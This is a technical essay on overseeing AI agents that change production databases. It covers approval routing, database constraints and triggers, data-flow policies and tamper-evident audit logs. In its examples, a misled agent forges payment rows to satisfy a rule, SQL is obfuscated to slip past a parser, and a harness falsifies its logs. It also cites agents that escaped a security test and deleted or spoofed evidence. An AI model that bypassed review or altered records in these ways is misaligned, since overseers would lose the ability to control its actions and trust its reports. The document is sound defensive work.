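Agents make a reviewer's job harder by producing more changes. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes 1,110 survey comments from software engineers at Google. Engineers reported spending time on checks in all ten uses of AI that the paper analyses, and some complained that colleagues could now generate code faster than anyone could review it. Sheng and colleagues, whose system requires a person's approval before agents' work reaches the main branch, expect verification to become the bottleneck. They have experimented with letting people query several unmerged branches at once and accept partial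 answers. This could help an analyst who wants a quick estimate, but not the rental firm, whose deletion has no effect until it reaches production.

The usual solution is to ask people to review fewer changes. DORA lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it leaves reviewers too little time for the risky ones. If the firm's agents proposed 120 changes a day and each took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take ten hours, but reviewing only the twelve that the routing rule sent to a person would take one hour.

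A batch grant covers many similar actions with one decision. Zhao recommends batch grants over having a person approve every action one at a time, which he says may encourage automation bias. In his example, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, and an auditor can still compare each email with the list. The rental firm might approve a nightly deletion of old cancellations for 30 days, with limits of 10 rows a night and 150 in total. About three bookings pass the three-year mark each day, so the job would normally stay well within both limits. A version with the "3 months" error would exceed them on the first night. The 150-row limit also stops an agent from splitting one large deletion into many small ones.

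Both methods depend on rules that can be wrong. If the firm routed changes only by the number of rows, the misled agent's update of three unpaid bookings would pass without anyone seeing it. The rule should also depend on which table and columns a change affects, and changes to payment status should always go to a person. A batch should contain only repetitions of one operation. Baolin and Harvey recommend small, reviewable units for AI-written code, and putting forty unrelated changes under one approval would go against that advice.

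The firm can also make each review easier. For the faulty V215, the approval page could show this above the SQL:

```
Request:             cancelled bookings older than three years
Agent expected:      1,840 rows
Trial deleted:       61,000 of 200,000 rows
Latest return date:  June 2026
```

A return date from this summer can't belong to a booking more than three years old. The pipeline has to compute these figures itself, because a misled agent could write a reassuring summary.

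None of this measures how often approvers catch faulty database changes. A firm could measure its own rate by copying Anthropic's experiment. It would occasionally show an approver a faulty migration that the pipeline was set never to run, and count how often the approver refused it.

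## Rules that the database itself enforces

Reviewers miss errors, and an agent with a live connection can send SQL that has bypassed review, trial runs and policy checks. The database can still reject a statement that violates a constraint, which is a rule in the table's definition. It checks the constraint as part of the write, regardless of whether the statement came from an approved migration, an employee or a misled agent.

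Nor does it matter how the author worded the statement. The block that assembles the word DELETE from two halves hides the deletion from a parser, but the database applies its rules to the rows themselves. (An account that may alter the table can drop the constraint first, so the agent's account should not have that privilege.)

*When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) points out that Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model, wanted the rules that data must satisfy to be stored in the database's catalogue, not in application programs. But rules that span several rows or tables take a lot of computation to check, and most databases support only a few kinds, so developers moved the rest into application code. An agent that writes its own SQL bypasses that code and the rules in it.

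### What each kind of rule can express

| Mechanism | A rule for the rental firm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| NOT NULL | Every booking has a status code | Very little |
| CHECK | The return date isn't before the pick-up date | One test for each row written |
| Primary key or UNIQUE | No two bookings share a number | An index to maintain |
| Exclusion constraint | No car has two bookings for the same day | An index to maintain |
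| Foreign key | Every invoice belongs to an existing booking | A lookup in the other table |
| Trigger | Nobody deletes a booking less than three years old | Code that somebody must write, test and maintain |
| Assertion | Every settled booking has a payment | Checks on writes to either table; few databases offer it |

The first five are declarations, meaning that the firm states the condition and the database determines when to test it. They have some surprising gaps. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, a CHECK passes if its condition is true or null. Suppose the firm adds a CHECK that `status_code` must be 1, 2 or 3. The 412 bookings marked "no-show", which the agent's mapping left without a code, would pass. NOT NULL would catch them. If V214 declared the new column NOT NULL just before dropping the old one, PostgreSQL would return an error for the empty codes while "no-show" was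 still in the table.

A CHECK constraint can use only the values in the row being written. PostgreSQL tests it only when somebody inserts or updates that row, so it can't prevent a deletion. PostgreSQL also assumes that the condition always gives the same result for the same row. If the condition calls a stored function and somebody rewrites that function, the rule changes without any change to the constraint, and PostgreSQL doesn't retest the existing rows.

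A foreign key can prevent a deletion. Suppose the firm keeps its invoices like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE invoices (
    id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    booking_id integer NOT NULL
        REFERENCES bookings (id) ON DELETE RESTRICT,
    amount numeric CHECK (amount > 0)
);
```

Some of the 61,000 cancelled bookings, say 9,000, have an invoice for a cancellation fee. When the agent runs its faulty DELETE, PostgreSQL rejects the whole statement because invoices still refer to some of those bookings. It deletes nothing, not even the 52,000 bookings without invoices. A single invoice would have been enough to block the statement. In autocommit mode, though, the three earlier statements of V214 have already taken effect, and the old status column is gone.

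The protection is partly luck, because the foreign key is there to protect invoices, not bookings. An agent that reads the error may sensibly exclude invoiced bookings and try again. The new statement breaks no rule and deletes 52,000 bookings, more than 50,000 of which are too recent to delete. The constraint would also reject the correct deletion if any of the 1,840 old bookings had an invoice, and the firm would then have to decide how long to keep bookings and their invoices.

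The ON DELETE setting determines what happens to invoices when someone tries to delete their bookings. RESTRICT and the default, NO ACTION, normally block the deletion. SET NULL would keep the invoice and clear its booking number, but the column's NOT NULL rule would prevent that here. CASCADE would delete the invoices along with the bookings, so the foreign key would increase the damage. PostgreSQL's manual suggests CASCADE for things that can't exist on their own, such as the lines of an order, and RESTRICT or NO ACTION for independent things.

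Foreign keys also slow some writes. For each deleted booking, PostgreSQL must check for matching invoices, and it doesn't automatically create an index on `invoices.booking_id`. Without one, deleting 1,840 bookings could mean reading the whole invoices table 1,840 times. Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key*, a manual page for another database, recommends adding this index for the same reason.

### Triggers and assertions

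All five declarations describe acceptable contents of the tables. A bookings table that has lost 59,160 rows can be perfectly acceptable in that sense. To prevent the loss itself, the firm needs a rule about the change, and a trigger can express one:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION refuse_deletion() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'booking % is less than three years old', OLD.id;
END $$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

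CREATE TRIGGER keep_recent_bookings
BEFORE DELETE ON bookings FOR EACH ROW
WHEN (OLD.return_date >= current_date - interval '3 years')
EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_deletion();
```

This is the most direct protection against the rental firm's mistake. The original DELETE fails at the first booking that is too recent, both on the live connection and in the pipeline. Splitting it into thirteen smaller deletions doesn't avoid the failure. The corrected DELETE runs normally. The error message includes the booking and the reason, which should help a mistaken agent see that its interval is wrong.

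The trigger's author might not notice that it doesn't fire on TRUNCATE, which empties a table without deleting its rows one at a time. PostgreSQL allows only per-statement triggers on TRUNCATE, not per-row ones, so the firm would need a second trigger for that command. More generally, Kalumin and Deshpande point out that developers have to find every kind of change that could break a rule and write code for each. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) adds that triggers introduce procedural logic that is hard to reason about.

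An assertion is a declared rule that can span tables. This one, in Oracle's dialect, would reject the misled agent's update, which marked three unpaid bookings as settled:

```sql
CREATE ASSERTION settled_means_paid CHECK (
    NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT 'a settled booking without a payment'
        FROM bookings b
        WHERE b.payment_status = 'settled'
        AND NOT EXISTS (
            SELECT 'a payment' FROM payments p
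            WHERE p.booking_id = b.id)));
```

It would also reject the deletion of a settled booking's only payment. Assertions have been in the SQL standard since 1992, but Kalumin and Deshpande know of only one major database that supports them, Oracle 26ai. According to Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION*, an assertion can't count or add up rows, call a user-defined function, or refer to today's date. It therefore couldn't express "at most five open bookings per customer" by counting bookings, or express any rule about the last three years.

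Assertions also require more work than simpler constraints. To create one, the database runs the assertion's whole query over the existing data, and Oracle advises tuning that query like any other. Oracle's *Maintaining Data Integrity in Database Applications* recommends ordinary constraints wherever they can enforce the rule.

### SQL that models write when the schema omits the rules

If a rule is missing from the database, whoever writes a statement has to remember it. Kalumin and Deshpande tested how well language models do this. They used a university database with two groups of three tables, one for people (persons, students and instructors) and one for teaching content. They chose six rules that its schema didn't declare. Four required identifiers, names or emails to be unique across the tables in a group. One limited each instructor to five advisees, and one required everybody with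 the same role to have the same access profile.

Each of the six rules had a concrete task, such as adding one person, with nearly every value given. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra each wrote SQL for every task five times, for a total of 60 answers. Both models then repeated the tasks with all six rules in the prompt.

In the first round, none of the 60 answers contained any check. That sounds worse than it is, because no model could have guessed a limit of five advisees. It does show what a firm should expect if its rules exist only in application code or in employees' heads. The second round is the fairer test:

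| With the rules in the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| Add a condition, so that a violating write changes no rows and raises no error | 40 |
| Check first, and raise an error on a violation | 15 |
| No guard | 4 |
| Empty response | 1 |

The 40 conditional writes usually protect the data, but they can mislead the agent. Suppose an agent tries to add a car booking only if the customer has fewer than five. If the customer already has five, the database inserts nothing but still reports success, with a count of zero. An agent that doesn't check the count will tell the customer that the car is reserved.

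The added checks also made the SQL much longer. For the rule on personal identifiers, the average answer grew from 16 words to 153, and several answers contained placeholders that the database would have stored as real values. A reviewer would have to verify all of this SQL for every write, but would need to check a declared constraint only once.

The researchers read and classified the SQL but did not run it against competing writers. The test was small, covering six rules and two models, and neither model could try its statements and correct them. An agent with a database connection might do better, but it might notice a mistake only after the database rejected something.

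### How two correct checks can break a rule

Most of the 55 answers that included a check had a subtler fault. Suppose the rental firm allows each customer at most five open bookings. One customer has four, and two agents each try to add another at the same time.

| Step | Agent A's transaction | Agent B's transaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts four open bookings | |
| 2 | | Counts four open bookings |
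| 3 | Inserts a booking | |
| 4 | | Inserts a booking |
| 5 | Commits | |
| 6 | | Commits |

The customer now has six. Both agents checked and counted correctly, but neither transaction could see the other's uncommitted row. Database researchers call this write skew, in which two transactions read the same data, write different rows, and together break a rule that each one followed. It is an example of a serialization anomaly, PostgreSQL's term for a result that could not occur if the transactions ran one at a time, in any order. If A had finished before B started, B would have counted five and stopped.

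A trigger that counts the customer's bookings has the same weakness, because its query can't see the uncommitted row either. The three-year trigger doesn't have this weakness, because it checks only the row being deleted. Unique constraints are also safe, because when two transactions insert the same booking number, the index makes the second wait until the first has finished.

PostgreSQL's SERIALIZABLE isolation level is a general remedy. According to PostgreSQL's *SSI*, a transaction that would do the right thing when run alone will also do it among any mix of serializable transactions, or the database will roll it back with an error. In the example, one agent's insert would fail. On the retry, that agent would count five bookings and refuse the sixth.

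Only one of the 60 answers used this remedy with retries. A likely reason is that SQL alone isn't enough. PostgreSQL's *Serialization Failure Handling* says that applications must be ready to repeat a transaction that fails in this way, so a surrounding program has to recognise the error and start again from the first query. A model asked to write the SQL for one insert has no obvious place to put that program. SERIALIZABLE also isn't PostgreSQL's default, and it protects the rule only if the other writers use it too.

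Some answers used locks instead. Locking a whole table closes the gap, but every other writer to that table has to wait, and one answer locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Other answers locked only one related row, such as the row for the instructor whose advisees they were counting. That works if every writer follows the same convention, but separate runs of an agent each invent their own. Another answer to the same task was a plain UPDATE that took no such lock.

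### Constraint indexes

Kalumin and Deshpande propose extending to other rules what a unique index does for duplicates, checking the rule and making conflicting writers wait. They call the result a constraint index. It holds just enough information in memory to test one rule. For the limit of five bookings, that would be one counter per customer, and an insert would go like this:

1. The transaction takes a lock on the customer's number and holds it until it ends.
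2. It looks up the counter, which says four.
3. It raises the counter to five and notes how to undo the change.
4. It inserts the booking.
5. It commits, or, if something fails, sets the counter back to four before it releases the lock.

The second agent waits at step 1. When it gets the lock, the counter is at five, so the agent receives an error. Agents adding bookings for other customers don't have to wait.

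Today, developers usually get a similar guarantee from a shadow table, an extra table of counters or combined identifiers that every write has to keep up to date. The researchers compared the two approaches in PostgreSQL 16 on a database of about 5.7 million people and other entities, with 256 clients writing at once. The figures are in transactions per second.

| Work | No rule enforced | Faster shadow-table method | Constraint index |
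|---|---|---|---|
| Add a person (identifier and email unique across three tables) | 87,700 | 57,800 | 79,600 |
| Change a student's adviser (at most five students each) | 49,200 | 25,200 | 38,700 |
| Link a person to a piece of content (limits on both sides) | 91,900 | 36,600 | 88,100 |
| A mixture of operations under several rules | 52,600 | 37,100 | 44,400 |

When constraint indexes enforced all the rules in a test, the database ran at 79 to 99 per cent of its speed without rules, and 1.09 to 2.41 times as fast as with the better shadow-table method. Checking the rules with ordinary queries, the method closest to what the models wrote, was far slower in some cases. For example, adding an identity card ran at 5,300 transactions per second with queries and 32,900 with the index. The query method was also still open to write skew. The researchers didn't measure PostgreSQL's existing remedy,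 SERIALIZABLE with retries, so the test doesn't show whether constraint indexes are better.

The prototype also lacks the protection that makes a database rule useful against an agent, because the agent can bypass it. It checks a write only if the writer calls the index's functions in the same transaction, so a plain INSERT without those calls goes unchecked. The researchers also wrote the structures for each rule by hand. The speeds suggest that databases could enforce many more rules than they do without becoming too slow, but the rental firm can't yet install the prototype and rely on it to constrain an agent.

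### Rules about where a row's values come from

Some rules concern how one row derives from others. The tax agent that enters a Porsche without a receipt breaks such a rule, and so does an agent that deducts the full price of a steak dinner when the law allows half. Summers describes enforcing these rules with data flow control, in which a policy names the source tables, the destination table, and a condition that links them. The policy for meals has receipts as its source and expenses as its destination. It allows a row into the expenses table only if the agent deducts at most half of the cost or the receipt isn't for a meal.

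The policy applies whenever a statement reads receipts and writes expenses. A CHECK on the expenses table couldn't express it, because the category is in the other table. Suppose the agent copies all its receipts into expenses and has a model estimate what share of each was for business. A program called Passant rewrites the agent's statement before the database runs it, roughly like this:

```sql
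INSERT INTO expenses
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT *, predict_biz_use(item, cost) AS biz_use
      FROM receipts) r
WHERE biz_use <= 0.5 OR cat <> 'Meal';
```

The last line is the policy. If the model estimates 80 per cent for both the dinner and a taxi, only the taxi row reaches the expenses table. A second policy, which handles the Porsche, requires every new expense to come from a receipt with the same number. If any expense doesn't, the policy cancels the whole statement.

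As with the models' conditional writes, it matters whether a rule removes a row or cancels the statement. The meal policy leaves out the dinner without an error, so the agent may report that it entered every receipt. Cancelling with an error seems the safer default for an agent's writes.

#### Checking totals and averages

A derived row can combine thousands of others. Suppose the rental firm publishes average spending by town and has a rule that no figure may describe a single customer. To enforce the rule, the system has to know which bookings went into each average. Databases can record this information, called provenance, but recording it in full can make a query up to 10,000 times slower.

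Passant avoids this by computing only what the policy needs, as part of the query itself. While the database averages the prices for each town, it also counts the different customers and drops any town where the count is one. The condition depends on which rows contributed, not on the order in which the database combined them. If the order mattered, the same query could pass one day and fail the next, because databases choose between equivalent ways of running it.

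Summers tested one policy on five database engines (DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server) with queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for analysis. The average overhead was about zero, and some queries ran faster with the policy. In the detailed results for DuckDB, the overhead was below 10 per cent for every query but one, whose EXISTS condition Passant had to turn into a slower join. Recording full provenance slowed some of the same queries by 2,000 to 75,000 per cent.

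That test used read-only queries and a simple policy that no row violated. The overhead was noticeable on small updates, such as the 1,000 status changes that GPT-5.2 also judged, because each update did so little work. It hardly matters for an agent, which takes seconds to write a statement.

The method has more important gaps. It covers inserts, updates and query results but has no policy for deletions, so it wouldn't have helped with V214. It doesn't yet handle queries with negation or recursion. It checks each query separately, so it can't detect a violation spread over several. Because Passant rewrites statements before they reach the database, an agent that can connect to the database without going through Passant can bypass its policies.

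### False values that satisfy every rule

A database can enforce only the rules somebody has stated. The three-year limit was in an employee's request, not in the schema, and the trigger exists only if somebody at the firm thought to make the limit a permanent rule. Kalumin and Deshpande suggest that software could look for unstated rules in application code and existing data, though they haven't built this. A candidate rule would only raise alerts at first, then start to block writes once experience showed it was right.

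Even a complete set of rules can't establish that a value is true. Suppose the misled agent tries to settle the three bookings and the firm's rule blocks it because they have no payments. If the agent can also write to the payments table, it can insert three rows with plausible amounts and today's date. The database then accepts the changes because the bookings exist, the amounts are positive, and every settled booking has a payment, even though no money has arrived. Similarly, a steak dinner recorded as office supplies passes the meal policy.

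The firm can make this harder by requiring each payment to derive from a row in the file its bank sends every night. The agent would then have to forge a bank record as well. This requirement helps only if the agent can't write to the table of bank records.

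## Tamper-evident change records and what they prove

The misled agent's three invented payments could go unnoticed for months. When an accountant finds them, she will want to know which account inserted them, whether anyone approved the change, and whether somebody has since edited the evidence. Answering the first two questions requires a change record, which stores a change's text, author, checks, approval and result. Answering the third requires a tamper-evident record. People can still alter such a record, but a later check can reveal that they did.

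### What the record contains

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a record with eight fields for each action an agent takes. For the corrected V215, the fields might read like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposes V215 and expects to delete 1,840 bookings |
| Policy evaluation | Version 12 of the firm's rules required a person's approval |
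| Human approval | m.okafor approved grant g-0871 after seeing the trial's results |
| Execution | The exact SQL that the pipeline sent to rental-production |
| Effects | 1,840 rows deleted |
| Context | Hashes of the ticket and other sources that the agent read |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's and the pipeline's software |
| Delegation | The employee who gave the agent the task |

The record has separate fields for intent and execution because the SQL that reaches the database may differ from what the agent proposed. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

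Separate fields also make an investigation easier. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a prompt injection and compared their system with a plain log file. A text search of the log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a query on their system's policy field returned only that one. A log with separate fields but no cryptography would probably have worked as well.

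Before hashing a record, the software has to write it in a fixed form. `{"rows": 1840, "table": "bookings"}` means the same with its two items swapped, but the hash would be different, and an auditor could mistake the difference for tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues use an encoding that fixes the order of the items and the format of numbers.

### How a chain exposes an edit

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, which isn't true of the checksums that Flyway stores. A hash chain computes the code for record number i from the previous code, the number i and the record itself:

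h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, r_i)

The first record uses a fixed starting value, h_0. Each code is an input to the next, so every code depends on all the records before it.

Suppose the firm ran the faulty V215 before it had set any row limits. Its log contains three records, shown here with invented and shortened codes.

| i | Record r_i | h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m.okafor approves V215, expecting 1,840 rows | 4b7e |
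| 2 | The pipeline runs V215 and deletes 61,000 rows | c019 |
| 3 | The pipeline runs V216 and drops `status` | 8d52 |

An administrator who wants to hide the loss changes "61,000" to "1,840" in record 2. A verifier checks the log by recomputing every code, starting from h_0.

| What the administrator alters | Codes now in the log | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | 4b7e, c019, 8d52 | Record 2 gives e6a3, but the log has c019 |
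| Record 2 and its code | 4b7e, e6a3, 8d52 | Record 2 matches, but record 3 gives 17f0 instead of 8d52 |
| Record 2, its code and the code of record 3 | 4b7e, e6a3, 17f0 | Everything matches |

The third attack works because the hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the whole log can recompute the rest of the chain. The administrator could also delete records 2 and 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain. Checking the remaining chain therefore would not reveal the deletion.

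Rewriting records is harder if each code also depends on a secret key, because someone without the key can't compute new codes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each. In the most elaborate kind, the attacker forged the first record's code and copied it into the second record to make the chain look continuous. The verifier detected all 500 attempts, but the attacker never had the key. A firm's administrator may well have it, because the logging software needs it for every new record.

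### Copies that the operator can't alter

An anchor is a copy of the latest code in a place that the log's operator can't change. If the firm had emailed "8d52, three records" to its outside auditor, the auditor would see that the rewritten log ends in 17f0 instead. The auditor can use the number of records to detect a shortened log. One anchor doesn't show which record changed, but a series narrows it down, because the log will still match every anchor made before that record was added.

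Anchors also help detect an operator who keeps two histories. The firm could show its auditor a log in which V215 deleted 1,840 bookings and show its insurer one in which it deleted 61,000, and each chain would be valid when checked alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log in this way at ten places. Their verifier detected none of the forks without anchors and all ten with them.

An anchor protects only the records that existed when it was made. If the firm anchors once a night, an administrator can rewrite that day's records any time before the anchor. Anchoring more often shortens this window but may cost more. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation an anchor used on a test blockchain and estimated the cost at assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on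 top of it. At the lower price, the rental firm could anchor each of its 120 daily changes separately for about 28 cents a day.

A tamper-evident change record probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that storage that accepts each record once and never allows changes is enough for an internal audit. They say two companies that already trust the same auditor or timestamping service may find it simpler and cheaper to use that. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral party to keep the records.

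Agents, like administrators, might alter a log. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cites an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. Brömme concludes that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records inside an environment that the agents can influence. He adds that an anchor proves only that a record existed in this form no later than a certain time. A compromised system could suppress the real record and anchor a harmless substitute.

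### Proving one record among a million

Suppose a customer disputes the deletion of her booking, and the firm wants to show her lawyer the record of that change. With a plain chain and one anchor at the end, the lawyer would also need every later record to recompute the codes up to the anchor. In a log of a million records, the firm might have to hand over nearly all of them.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. It hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one code, the root, is left. With four records it looks like this:

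```
               root = H(h12, h34)
              /                  \
     h12 = H(a1, a2)       h34 = H(a3, a4)
        /       \             /       \
   a1 = H(r1)  a2 = H(r2)  a3 = H(r3)  a4 = H(r4)
```

To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the firm gives the lawyer the record and two codes, a1 and h34. The lawyer then

1. hashes the record to get a2,
2. hashes a1 with a2 to get h12,
3. hashes h12 with h34 to get a root, and
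4. compares that root with the anchored one.

If the firm had altered record 2, step 1 would give a different a2 and the final root would not match. The two codes reveal practically nothing about the other three records.

This is a proof of inclusion, and it needs one code for each level of the tree. Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 2^20, or 1,048,576, records, so a proof for one record among a million takes 20 codes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof for one record among two million takes 21 codes.

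Many systems combine the two structures. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the individual records, build a tree over every 100 of them, and chain the roots of the trees. Recording an event this way took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. With the chain alone, the verifier missed an edit to the last record because no later record depended on it. The verifier detected the edit once the software had built a tree that included that record.

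### Linking the script, the rules, the approval and the run

Hashes show whether a record has changed, but not who wrote it. To establish authorship, the writer signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In a keyed chain, by contrast, anyone who can check a code can also forge one, because both operations use the same key.

The firm can use signatures to tie the parts of a change together. When the approver accepts V215, the approval service signs the first of these records, and the pipeline signs the second after it has run the file:

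```
approval record
    script:        hash of V215
    rules:         hash of policy version 12
    trial:         hash of the trial's results
    approved by:   m.okafor
    signed:        approval service

execution record
    approval:      hash of the approval record
    SQL sent:      hash of the statements the pipeline ran
    result:        transaction 88214, 1,840 rows deleted
    signed:        pipeline
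```

An auditor works backwards from the execution record. She checks the pipeline's signature, then hashes the approval record and compares the result with the hash that the pipeline signed. The two would differ if someone had swapped in a different approval. Next she checks the approval service's signature and compares the approved script with the SQL that ran, which would not match if someone had edited V215 after the approval.

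The hash of the rules can settle a dispute about which version was in force when a change was approved. Suppose somebody raised the limit for large deletions from 5,000 to 100,000 rows on Monday, let the faulty V215 through on Tuesday, and restored the old limit on Wednesday. The rules would look sound to an auditor on Thursday, but their hash would not match the one in the approval record, which came from Tuesday's version.

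Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, because a name in a text field is easy to fake. These signatures are reliable only if the keys are protected. If one server holds the keys for both the approval service and the pipeline, an intruder on that server can sign a complete and consistent history of a change that nobody approved.

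A thief with a stolen key can also backdate what he signs. To limit this, Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that once the key's owner reports the theft, a verifier should reject any record signed with that key that reached an outside log after the reported time, whatever date the record carries. Forgeries that reached the log between the theft and the reported time still pass.

### Ledger databases

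So far the pipeline has kept the record separately from the data. A ledger database builds hashing into the tables themselves. Antonopoulos, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *SQL Ledger*, all at Microsoft, presented such a design for the company's Azure SQL Database. According to Microsoft, the feature is now also part of Azure SQL Managed Instance and of SQL Server from the 2022 version. It hashes data in three layers:

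1. The rows that a transaction changes become a Merkle tree, whose root represents the transaction.
2. A number of transactions become another tree, whose root represents a block.
3. The database hashes each block's root together with the previous block's, which forms a chain.

The hash of the latest block is the database digest. The customer stores digests outside the database, for example in immutable storage. To verify the data, the database recomputes the hashes from the current tables and compares them with the stored digests. Someone who controls the server can still edit the database's files directly, but the next verification will fail. An attacker who can also change the stored digests can make verification succeed.

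The rental firm's mistake would not make verification fail either, because a DELETE that matches 61,000 bookings is an ordinary transaction and the ledger would hash it like any other. In this case, the ledger's history table would be more useful to the firm than the hashes. It keeps the previous version of every row in an updatable ledger table, so the firm would get back the 59,160 bookings it meant to keep.

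Ledger digests are checked only if somebody runs the verification procedure. Vanhove (2026), in *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a January post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, warns that many customers set up ledger tables and then skip this step. He gives no figures, but as a Microsoft employee he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. A scheduled job can run the procedure, and an alarm should go off if the job fails to run or finds a mismatch.

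#### How the designs differ

*GlassDB* (Yue, Dinh and colleagues, 2022) compares Microsoft's design with two other commercial services, Amazon's QLDB and Alibaba's LedgerDB, and with the paper's own research system, also called GlassDB. An important difference is how hard it is to prove that a value is current. An inclusion proof shows only that a value was in the database at some point. If the firm asks whether booking 48213 is settled, a dishonest server could return last month's genuine row, "unpaid", with a valid proof. The table lists the quantity that each system's proof size grows with.

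| System | Data | Proof that history has only grown | Proof that a value is current |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLDB | Relational | Logarithm of the number of transactions | Number of transactions |
| LedgerDB | Keys and values | Logarithm of the number of transactions | Number of transactions |
| SQL Ledger | Relational | Number of blocks | Number of transactions |
| GlassDB | Keys and values | Logarithm of the number of blocks | Logarithms of the numbers of blocks and keys |

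The first three hash the history of transactions but don't fully protect the indexes that locate the latest value. To verify that a row is current, a client has to check every transaction since it was written. GlassDB builds its tree over the current state of the data, so it can use a short path through the tree to prove that a value is the latest.

The designs also differ in speed. QLDB updated its log before each transaction could finish, which Yue and colleagues blame for its low throughput. LedgerDB, SQL Ledger and GlassDB hash transactions in batches in the background, so a client waits briefly for its proof. Yue and colleagues report that GlassDB was faster than the other three on every workload. They tested their own rebuilt versions of those three systems, so the result applies to the designs, not the commercial products.

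The rental firm couldn't easily adopt any of this. Amazon ended support for QLDB in July 2025. GlassDB stores values under keys and doesn't accept SQL such as V215. PostgreSQL, which the firm uses, has no built-in ledger tables, so the firm would have to move to a Microsoft database or keep its own chain. QLDB's closure is a reason to keep digests and records in a form that other software can verify.

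### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

Auditors ask separately whether the events recorded in a set of books happened and whether the books include every event. Hash chains and signatures protect the integrity of what somebody recorded. Zhao argues that they can't show that the records are complete, however good the cryptography is.

Take the claim "somebody approved every deletion from the bookings table in September", and two possible histories of that month.

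| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions through the pipeline | 22, all approved | The same 22, all approved |
| Deletions over the live connection | None | One, without approval |
| The firm's signed log | 22 deletions | The same 22 deletions |
| The claim | True | False |

The log is byte-for-byte identical in both columns. Its signatures, chain and any anchors are identical too, because they depend only on what the firm put into the log. An auditor who reads only these records must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. Accepting the claim would be wrong for the second history and rejecting it would be wrong for the first, so the only safe verdict is that the claim can't be decided from these records.

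Zhao proves this for any claim and any set of records from which the audited party could have omitted a violating action. He assumes that the party may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate. Invented records would only make the auditor's position worse.

To contradict the claim that every deletion was approved, an auditor needs one deletion and a complete log of approvals that doesn't cover it. Supporting the claim is harder, because she needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved deletion, wherever it came from. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for their recorder, which explicitly does not aim for completeness. If an action bypasses the recorder, no record of it exists.

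### A test with 28 false records

As evidence that this happens in practice, Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an agent. It passes messages to the model, carries out the tool calls and writes the log. In the experiment, a hash chain flagged none of 28 false records, while an outside log flagged all 28.

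The researchers added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding harness called aider, then made the harness falsify that log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification every time. This result was certain in advance because the harness computed the hashes after making the changes, so the experiment is more a demonstration than a measurement.

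A separate process that the harness couldn't control kept the outside log. It recorded every message between harness and model, every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared the two logs and counted entries found only in the outside log as omissions, and entries found only in the harness's log as fabrications or alterations.

Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew what was false. In harder tests, they altered one item in each record and applied the comparison to one record at a time.

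| Test | False records detected | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | Not reported |
| Records in five formats, from runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 at first, 1 after further exceptions |
| Runs with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The exceptions cover text that a harness may legitimately write itself. The researchers added some of them after reading the second set of records, so the third row is the fairest test. In that row, the comparison also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 records that nobody had tampered with, and these omissions were real. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It lost tool calls in this way, or for one similar reason, in 19 of its 28 runs.

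#### Readers as a substitute

A reader who has only one account of events has nothing to compare it with, and so may miss a false record. Dai and colleagues tested three language models and a panel of people on 115 altered records and their originals. Two of the models detected 49 per cent of the alterations. The third detected 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered records. The panel, judging by majority, detected 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 per cent. The researchers had chosen alterations that were hard to spot, so cruder ones might be easier to detect.

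#### A harness that also lies to the model

The researchers also built a harness that changed the result of a failed software test to "passed" before either the model or the log received it, so the log of messages contained the false result too. The other half of the outside log had recorded the test program's own failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. Similarly, an agent's software could report 1,840 deleted rows to the model and to its own log when the real number was 61,000, and only the database's own count would show the difference.

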